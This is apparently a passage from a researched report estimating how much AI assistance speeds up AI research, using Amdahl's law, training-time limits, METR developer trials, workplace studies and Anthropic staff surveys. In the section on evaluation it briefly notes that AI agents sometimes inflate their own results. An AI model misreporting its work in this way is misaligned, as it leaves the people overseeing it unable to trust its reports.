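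AI research is a relatively easy case because most of it happens on a company's own computers. The company can see where its AI systems fail and create training tasks that target those failures. Slow feedback is therefore more likely to delay the automation of other work than to prevent a fourfold gain in training efficiency. Slow feedback still matters for research decisions that only a long training run can test.

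## How much do engineering, training time and evaluation hold research back?

Even a company with plenty of chips and data must do a lot of other work before a new training method improves one of its models. Engineers program the method, test it on models of several sizes and combine it with other changes. The company then trains a full-size model, which can take months. AI systems have already made the programming much faster, but how much this speeds up research as a whole depends on how long the other steps take and whether researchers can find ways around them.

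### From proposal to final run

Suppose a researcher proposes a new way to normalise the numbers that pass between a model's layers. Colleagues first decide whether to give the idea staff time and a share of the chips. The researcher then designs a fair comparison with the existing method, writes the code, and trains two small models, one with the change and one without. The first result may be wrong because of a bug, which the researcher then has to find and fix. If the change helps, the team tries it in larger models, where training may become unstable or the benefit may shrink. The team also has to check that the change makes the model better at useful tasks, not only at predicting text.

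The team then combines the change with everything else planned for the next model. Much of the gain can disappear at this stage, as it did when Gundlach and colleagues combined several newer components. The final training run follows, and mistakes there cost the most.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O∗NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks. It is named after O∗NET, an American government database of about 1,000 occupations, whose entry for computer researchers is too vague to show what AI has taken over. Envisioning's *O∗NET for AI R&D* gives Epoch AI's six categories as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. "Run" covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping released models available to users. An idea like the one above may go through most of these six categories again at each model size.

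Epoch AI also rates how far current AI systems automate each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). A rating of 2 means AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person leads the work and reviews everything. A rating of 4 means AI completes most of the task from a general request and a person approves the result. The ratings are the team's own judgement. The team split a task in two wherever AI seemed likely to automate one part much earlier than the other, and paid special attention to tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training method.

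Counting automated tasks doesn't show how much faster research goes, because some tasks take far longer than others. AI systems may also not need to do some tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

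1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. To see what this means for research, suppose that one idea takes 50 working days. Deciding and designing take 5 days, coding and debugging 20, waiting for training runs 15, and analysis, evaluation and merging 10. These numbers are only an illustration, but they make coding 40% of the work.

| What AI speeds up | Days the idea now takes | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
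| Coding becomes twice as fast | 40 | 1.25x |
| Coding becomes instant | 30 | 1.67x |
| Everything except waiting becomes ten times as fast | 18.5 | 2.7x |
| Everything except waiting becomes instant | 15 | 3.3x |

Even if AI made everything else instant, a 4x speed-up would require the part it doesn't accelerate to take at most a quarter of the original time, or 12.5 days here. The 15 days of waiting already exceed that. If AI made everything else only ten times as fast, the limit would fall to a sixth of the original time.

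Researchers' accounts from 2024, reported in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, suggested a similar limit. Six participants expected that AI agents able to pass a set of research tests could automate a significant part of AI research. Some participants' descriptions of their daily work implied that such agents might do the work that fills half their hours, which by Amdahl's law would at most double the pace of research. One participant warned that counting hours could greatly understate or overstate the effect, and two objected that real research is more open-ended than the tests.

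Amdahl's law is the same formula as the CES function for labour and compute with p = −1, a value close to the most pessimistic of the economists' estimates. The law assumes that every idea needs the same steps in the same proportions.

A company can also get much of the way to such a limit without noticing it. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI help, and saw no bottlenecks. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes this as evidence against the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but not against bottlenecks that appear later. Amdahl's law shows why bottlenecks could still appear later. If a quarter of the work can't go any faster, making the rest three times as fast doubles the overall pace. Making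 the rest ten times as fast gives 3.1x, and no further improvement can take the total past 4x.

### Spending the saved time differently

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that people will shift their effort to whatever AI can't yet do. They will, but Amdahl's law already allows for this. The 1.67x speed-up comes from researchers spending the 20 days they no longer need for coding on the other steps of their next idea.

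To go faster than that, researchers have to choose different projects. Suppose another project would teach them just as much but needs 90 days of coding and only 10 of everything else, perhaps because elaborate software gets the same information from much smaller training runs. Nobody would choose it over the 50-day project while people write the code. Once coding is instant, it takes 10 days, and research goes five times as fast. (Comparing this project with and without AI would show a tenfold saving, which overstates the gain because nobody would have done it without AI.)

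Researchers can also work on other ideas while they wait for a run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers already have AI agents working on several tasks at once. In the 50-day example, instant coding would cut the time an idea needs someone's attention from 35 days to 15, so the same people could pursue 2.3 times as many ideas if they had the chips to test them. Working on several ideas at once doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

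Engineering is the easiest of these limits to relax, and newer models continue to relax it. In the pilot trial described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 to speed up a training script got as far in about 4.4 hours as people using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. But running time is easy to measure, unlike most research results.

### Training runs that take months

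Each step of a training run starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so adding researchers can't shorten a run already under way. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note, estimated that a leading company's training run took about three months and that its major models came one to two years apart. If research and training never overlapped, instant research would still leave three months between models. That is a 4x speed-up if the original gap was one year and 8x if it was two.

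Forethought's main workaround is to use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. If methods become 30 times as efficient, a company could cut the run to a third of its length and still have ten times the effective compute. But the part of the gain that shortens training can't also improve the model, so with a fourfold gain the company can train an equally good model in a quarter of the time, train a better model in the same time, or split the gain between the two.

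The research note estimates how much retraining would slow progress, assuming that AI does all the research and that efficiency must double about five times before the pace of research doubles. Halving the training time takes one more doubling, so each doubling of the overall pace takes six efficiency doublings instead of five, or about 20% longer. If the pace of research would otherwise double after a single efficiency doubling, retraining raises the requirement to two. The estimate also assumes that a company can divide a shorter run efficiently among its chips. If it can't, retraining could slow progress much more.

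A simulation in the same note gives a larger delay. It starts when AI takes over all research, with methods improving about ten times as fast as in 2025, and measures the time until simulated capability becomes infinite. Infinite capability is impossible in reality, but the comparison shows how much training time matters.

| Efficiency doublings before the pace of research doubles | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
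|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the simulation, retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long because companies have no time to prepare. The estimate that retraining makes it only 20% longer assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. This lower estimate seems closer to what would happen, since AI has so far taken over research work bit by bit, but a sudden jump in ability would make the simulation more relevant.

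Companies can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch, by changing its instructions, the software around it or its post-training. Forethought cites an analysis which found that a single improvement of this kind often helped as much in a particular area as using more than five times the training compute. Release dates also suggest that models can come out less than three months apart even if a training run takes three months. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, so Anthropic must have either overlapped its training runs or built on existing work. However, post-training runs are getting longer. Forethought's most radical suggestion is that AI researchers might design systems that hardly need training, but there is no working example of this.

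Training time is a bigger obstacle to a rapid series of ever smarter AI researchers than to one fourfold gain in efficiency. Researchers can look for efficient methods in shorter runs, and keep looking while a long run is under way. They need the full-size run mainly to confirm that the methods work together at that scale.

### Telling a real gain from a lucky result

Small improvements are hard to detect. By Mertens and colleagues' estimate of how MMLU-Pro scores rise with compute, a method equivalent to 1.2x the compute would raise the score of a model that gets half the questions right by only 1.6 percentage points. If two models each answer a separate random set of questions, each set needs about 8,000 questions for that difference to be twice its standard error. A 4x method would raise the score by almost 12 points, and about 150 questions per set would be enough. Giving both models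 the same questions reduces these numbers, but the smaller gain still requires far more questions. Most useful methods are worth far less than 4x, so researchers have to build a fourfold gain from improvements that are each hard to detect.

Text loss is more precise because it averages over very many tokens, but it misses most of what models learn in post-training.

Having AI systems propose more ideas makes the problem worse. By chance alone, about 2.3% of useless ideas will beat the baseline by two standard errors or more, so a company that tests 1,000 useless ideas will get about 23 apparent successes. Repeating the tests would eliminate nearly all of them but would take more compute. Someone also has to check the reports, since AI agents sometimes inflate their own results.

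Repeating experiments on small models doesn't show whether a method that works in them will also work in large ones. Even the best new optimisers had a smaller advantage in larger models. Forethought is more optimistic about extrapolating from small models, because OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This is good evidence that researchers can predict how one method will scale. Choosing between two methods is harder, because their scaling curves may be close together or cross at a size that nobody has tested.

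### Why better models are harder to measure

Ho and colleagues point out that a benchmark can distinguish between models only while they get some questions right and others wrong. Under the MMLU-Pro relationship above, a 4x gain would raise a model's score from 50% to 62%, but from 98% to only 98.7%.

METR's time horizon, which is based on task length, was meant to stay useful for longer, but by March 2026 even METR's tasks were nearly too easy. Cotra, who works there, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress.

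The human completion times used to measure time horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different ways of handling this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

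Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that the $100,000 cost of the GPQA science benchmark shocked many academics in 2024, and argues that costs will keep rising as AI becomes more capable. Human trials of long tasks also take a long time. If three experts each attempted 100 week-long tasks, they would spend a combined total of almost six years on them.

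*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 capability update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

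This gap is consistent with how companies train their models, since reinforcement learning works best on answers that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that the recent acceleration on benchmarks may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

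The gap between benchmark results and performance in real work may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work. The two figures cover different tasks, so the comparison doesn't directly test METR's method, but it is a reason not to assume that benchmark gains speed up research by the same amount.

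If AI can't take over evaluation, it could seriously limit the pace of research even if it is a small share of the work. If evaluation takes up a tenth of research time and everything else becomes instant, research could go at most ten times as fast. If more capable models also took two and a half times as long to evaluate, that limit would fall to four times.

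## How much faster do software engineers work with AI coding tools?

AI's effect on AI research is easiest to test in programming, because many people program and researchers can time each task. In the most careful trial, which used tools from early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Studies of newer tools in 2026 report that engineers finish roughly 25% to 50% more code changes, though the amount of software that reaches users seems to have grown less.

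### The early 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

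Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on corrections after another developer had reviewed the code.

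Because developers defined the tasks before the coin toss, AI couldn't improve the result just by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The researchers then fitted this equation:

ln T = α + β · AI + δ · ln F + error

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, included to correct for differences in task difficulty. The estimated effect of AI on task time, e^β − 1, was a 19% increase, with an interval from 2% to 39%, so developers worked about 0.84 times as fast with AI. A simple comparison of average times would have given a 34% increase, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder.

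Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers misjudged AI's effect even though they were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

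### Possible causes and objections

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code so well that AI could add little, and it slowed them down most on the kinds of task they had done before. The projects were large and complex, and they had many unwritten conventions that the AI didn't know. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Finally, developers overestimated how much it helped, so they kept using it on tasks they would have finished sooner alone. With AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it.

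The evidence for each cause is weak because it comes from comparing small groups of tasks. The small sample also makes the main result less certain. The original interval only narrowly excluded zero, and it became somewhat wider when the researchers allowed for chance in who took part as well as in which tasks they did. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against a large speed-up in this setting than for a slowdown of exactly 19%.

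Another objection is that the developers needed more practice, since only 44% had used Cursor before. But those who had used it slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. For developers with more than 50 hours of experience, the estimated effect of AI on speed is roughly zero, based on two people. The initial estimate was that they were about 25% faster with AI, but it included only one of the two. The other, who was slower with AI, later told the researchers that they had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial.

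Developers might also have done more within each task when they had AI, for example by adding extra tests. They did write 47% more code per hour of forecast work, although this difference could be due to chance. But developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

The objection about tools is stronger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the best models of its time, but better ones soon replaced it. Becker and colleagues did not claim their result would hold for later models, or for small new projects and unfamiliar code.

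### A follow-up that developers avoided

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out whole tasks. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
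| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so these numbers alone don't show that AI helped. METR thinks it did, and that the true speed-up was probably larger than measured, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI and some refused to take part as a result. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

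One such task can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, making the developer 2.1 times as fast. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will measure only a 1.1-fold speedup.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was. The recorded times were unreliable too, because people who use agents often do something else while the agent works.

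*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks developers had expected AI to help with most. This supports METR's view of the bias, since developers held back tasks of that kind. But 12% is still small, so the missing tasks would have to be very different from the remaining ones to bring the average anywhere near 2x. METR describes the data as "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up has grown.

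METR has not published another trial of this design. METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, shows that by November 2026 METR had turned to other methods, such as analysing records of people's work with agents. METR also ran a pilot trial with a fixed research task, but it compared two AI models and had no group working without AI.

### Studies inside companies

The first trials at large companies tested GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) cites experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which AI increased the number of tasks completed by 26%. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers gained most, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. These experiments used models weaker than GPT-4,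 so their results are mainly of historical interest.

Two studies from 2026 cover agents in ordinary workplaces. Both count pull requests, proposed changes to a program's code that colleagues review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. It used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

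The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and reached about 1.5x with further use. The company's output per engineer approached 2x only in the tenth month. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The added pull requests were also larger than before.

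However, the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. They might have used it more in months when they had more code to write, which would make AI look more effective than it is. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than an average.

At Microsoft, tens of thousands of engineers had access to Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that engineers who adopted these agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The gain lasted through the four months studied, so it wasn't just early enthusiasm. Microsoft's engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the 24% measures what the new agents added, not the total effect of AI. This study wasn't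 randomised either.

### Why the results differ so much

Some of the difference comes from the code. In METR's first trial, people worked on old projects they knew very well, where AI was least useful. A study by He and colleagues likewise found most of the gain in code repositories created since 2022 and hardly any in older ones. Seniority made little difference at their company, which suggests that the state of the code may matter more than the programmer's experience.

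The results also depend on what researchers count. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It estimates that autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved changes to code, by 40%, and that the cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately and total app use did not grow. People's limited time for apps may hold down total use, but the gap between commits and releases arises before anyone uses the software.

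Demirer and colleagues attribute this to steps that people still have to do. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which corresponds to p = −3 in the CES formula. If the two inputs had equal weights, unlimited AI effort could raise output by only 26% while human effort stayed the same. The measured gain in releases is already slightly larger, so the weights must be unequal, but an elasticity this low still implies a severe bottleneck. The estimate reflects how people worked with these tools at the time, and the elasticity could rise if AI took over more of the testing and reviewing.

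At the company with the 2x target, each code reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Quality didn't visibly suffer, since developers had to undo or repair merged changes no more often than before. However, *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from the company Faros AI, in which review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than output.

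A code change can pass automated tests and still not be useful. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI agents' changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. A study that counts passed tests will therefore find a larger benefit than one that counts only changes another developer accepts.

People also choose different tasks once they have AI. In a May 2026 note, METR (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people used to do, the speed-up on the tasks they now choose, and the increase in the value of their work. In one of its examples, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer's daily output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests to 4 of each.

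- The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, a speed-up of 1.67x.
- The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3x.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it has risen 2.24x.

All three numbers correctly describe the same engineer. The third is closest to labour uplift, which is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. METR asked developers in its trials to list tasks in advance, so the trials came closer to measuring the first number. People who describe how AI has changed their work are often thinking of the second.

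### Felt speed and measured speed

The gap between these measures also appears when people report their own gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question's wording.

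Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR was able to check the published work of two people who reported gains of 10x or more, and concluded that both had overstated the increase in value. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

Records of actual work give similar results. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions run by seven of its staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each successful piece of work, and METR compared this with the time its staff had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x. METR treats these as rough upper limits on the true gain, partly because the sessions included jobs that nobody would have done by hand and left out all work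 done without Claude Code.

The person with the largest time savings ran more than two agents at once on average, while most others ran little more than one. METR's developer trials measured time per task, so they may understate what people can achieve by running several agents at once. It isn't clear how valuable the additional work is.

The first trial offers one way to correct self-reports. Its developers believed they were working at 1.25x their speed without AI but were actually working at 0.84x, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's 3x by 1.5 gives 2x. This correction is very rough because it relies on 16 people using older tools, and METR knows of no other study that has compared perceived and measured speed for the same developers. Surveys also tend to cover newer tools than experiments do, so some of the gap between their results may reflect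 real improvement in the tools.

### From software work to AI research

For ordinary software work in early 2026, a labour uplift of about 1.2x to 1.5x fits the workplace studies best. People who work mostly on new code, or who are good at managing several agents, may have reached 2x or more. This range may be out of date by the end of 2026. METR's results for returning developers went from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up in less than a year, and the data in all of the workplace studies end by May 2026, before the release of Fable 5. In METR's fixed-task pilot, Fable 5 helped people much more than Opus 4.6 did.

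However, better models don't always produce a visible jump in output. He and colleagues found no clear increase in AI's benefit after the releases of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although they had no record of which model each developer used.

AI research differs from this work in ways that could make the gains larger or smaller. Researchers write many short programs that are each used for a single experiment, and AI tends to help more with new code than with existing code. Mistakes in these programs also matter less than mistakes in software with millions of users. But the shared code that companies use for their largest training runs is more like the projects in METR's first trial, since an unnoticed error could waste weeks of computing.

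As on benchmarks, AI does best at work that is easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that when progress is easy to verify, agents can complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but that they do much worse when the work requires strategic judgement. Choosing which experiment to run requires that kind of judgement.

Above all, programming is only part of research. Anthropic reports that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this does not mean they do eight times as much research. Unlike a finished app, an experiment also has to wait for chips.

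## What do AI company researchers' own reports and logs show?

Anthropic and OpenAI published figures in 2026 on how much AI helps their own researchers. In the best-known survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI lets them produce about four times as much. Most outside estimates of their labour uplift are between 1.5x and 3x. The companies' logs show rapid growth, mostly in effort, such as the hours AI agents run, or activity, such as lines of code and experiments. A few measures count results, but only on single tasks, and none counts improvements in training methods.

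### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

In 2025, Anthropic asked employees in its *Claude at Work Survey*, "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" They chose from ranges such as getting "20-40% more done in the same time". The wording leaves unclear whether to count extra work that nobody would have bothered with before.

In early 2026 Anthropic asked 16 people to estimate the productivity gains from Claude Opus 4.6. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5x, according to a reader's comment on Ryan Greenblatt's essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If only one of the 16 answered 700%, leaving out that answer lowers the mean to about 115%.

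Anthropic also relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed this argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Its own research had also shown that people are bad at judging AI's effect on their work. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It added that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

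A larger poll followed in March 2026, on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, reports that 130 people from the company's research teams took part. They compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much output.

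This poll avoids some of the earlier problems because its sample is eight times larger than the one for Opus 4.6 and its question excludes side projects that people take on only because AI makes them easy. But respondents still had to guess how they would manage without tools they use every day. They also estimated output, and METR's own survey found that people give much lower answers about the value of their work than about their speed.

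Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat below 4x, partly because of METR's research on overestimates. Dividing by 1.5, the rough correction from METR's first developer trial, would reduce 4x to about 2.7x.

### What a true 4x would mean

Anthropic first published the 4x figure in April 2026 in the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its safety tests. It gave few details of the survey behind the figure. Greenblatt responded that month on Redwood Research's blog. He wrote that if the figure were a true labour uplift, Anthropic would do equally well with no AI help and technical staff who worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking.

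Greenblatt uses a Cobb-Douglas model that gives labour a weight of 0.55. If labour quadruples and compute for experiments stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research on methods and one-third to larger training runs, which AI help doesn't affect. Overall progress would therefore be about 1.75 times as fast.

That is close to Anthropic's 2x threshold for a dramatic acceleration. Yet in the same system card, Anthropic described the acceleration from AI as "well short" of a doubling. This makes a true 4x labour uplift hard to believe. Greenblatt's guess was 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. By the same formula, a 1.55x labour uplift would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

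The argument depends heavily on the weight given to labour, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With a weight of 0.3, a true 4x would speed up overall progress by only 1.34x, which would fit Anthropic's description. With a weight of 0.7, the speedup would already have passed the 2x threshold.

Anthropic also estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it observed. If it observed 4x, that means about 40x, whereas Greenblatt's formula requires only 5.3x. Anthropic's estimate would fit that formula only if labour's weight were about 0.25. Greenblatt suggests instead that the survey mostly captured people's general impressions and that its numbers don't correspond to any exact kind of uplift.

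A true 4x would also have shortened Greenblatt's median estimate of the time until AI could fully take over coding from four years to about 1.3. Most of this change would have come from learning that AI was already more capable than Greenblatt had thought, and little from the faster progress itself.

One reader pointed out that a company's overall speed-up isn't the average of its employees' speed-ups. This could reconcile a high survey answer with slower progress, for example if the fastest people spend their saved time waiting for others. Another reader agreed but doubted that this was the main reason for the gap. Another suggestion was that faster engineering could make each new model a bigger improvement, and that better models might then ease the remaining bottlenecks.

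A commenter on Redwood Research's blog criticised two other common measures for ignoring how AI changes which work a company chooses to do. One is how long last week's work would have taken without AI, and the other is the share of work that AI does. Greenblatt's definition accounts for changes in the choice of work because it compares the value of everything the company achieves.

Anthropic's June post addressed part of Greenblatt's complaint by giving the sample size and describing the question. But it did not include the company's own estimate of the labour uplift.

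### What eight times as much code implies

In the second quarter of 2026, code merged per person at Anthropic was eight times its baseline. Anthropic gives that baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, so the choice matters only if the baseline includes 2025, when output had begun to rise.

Lines of code count activity, and Anthropic says that 8x almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July 2026 note, Kwa tried to work out what labour uplift the figure implies. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function and that AI speeds up only coding. Labour uplift is then

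U = M^a

M is the factor by which code output rose, and a is the share of time people spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and a = 0.5, U is 2.83.

The next version allows for different elasticities of substitution between coding and other work. People now divide their time differently, because AI has changed how much they can achieve in an hour of coding. If they choose the best division, then

U = (a·g^(σ−1) + 1 − a)^(1/(σ−1))

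M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here g is how many times faster people code, and σ is the elasticity. Anthropic hasn't published either number. But for any value of σ, only one value of g gives eight times as much code, and U follows from it.

Suppose someone used to spend four hours a day coding and four on other work, and now writes eight times as much code a day. That much code would previously have taken them 32 hours. If σ is 0.5, extra code has little value without more planning and analysis, so they cut their coding time to about 1.4 hours and must code 23 times as fast. If σ is 2, code can replace much of the other work, for example when an automated test saves hours of analysis. They then spend 6.7 hours coding and need to be only 4.8 times as fast.

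| Elasticity σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Labour uplift barely changes with σ, because a very large coding speed-up when extra code has little value gives about the same benefit as a smaller speed-up when extra code has more value. Kwa notes that this is partly luck. The effect of σ almost cancels out when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4 (e²). If output rose 20-fold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4x for σ = 0.5 and 6.0x for σ = 2, so the method will become less reliable as output grows.

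The 8x figure also helps narrow down σ. If σ were zero, people would need code and other work in fixed proportions, and code output could not have more than doubled. Kwa argues that σ is at least 0.5, since a lower value would mean staff code more than 23 times as fast and spend less than 17% of their time coding. Anthropic could check this by measuring how its staff divide their time.

The calculation so far treats all code as equally important, but AI probably speeds up quick scripts more than code in which a mistake could ruin a large experiment. Kwa therefore adds a version in which the speed-up for high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code. If people used to split their coding time equally between the two, low-stakes coding becomes about 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast, which gives a labour uplift of 2.5x. Other plausible splits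 give 2.3x to 2.7x.

### How solid is the estimate?

Uplift depends more on the share of time that researchers used to spend coding than on the elasticity. Kwa assumes that share was half, roughly the median of what people said was reasonable. But in the Cobb-Douglas version, a share of one-third gives an uplift of exactly 2x, and a smaller share gives less.

AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's first developer trial, changes made with AI added about 1.8 times as many lines as changes made without it (interval 1.2 to 2.6). If the same were true at Anthropic, the real increase in output would be about 4.4x, and labour uplift would be only 1.8x to 2.1x. Kwa doubts that the correction should be much larger. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and output then more than tripled.

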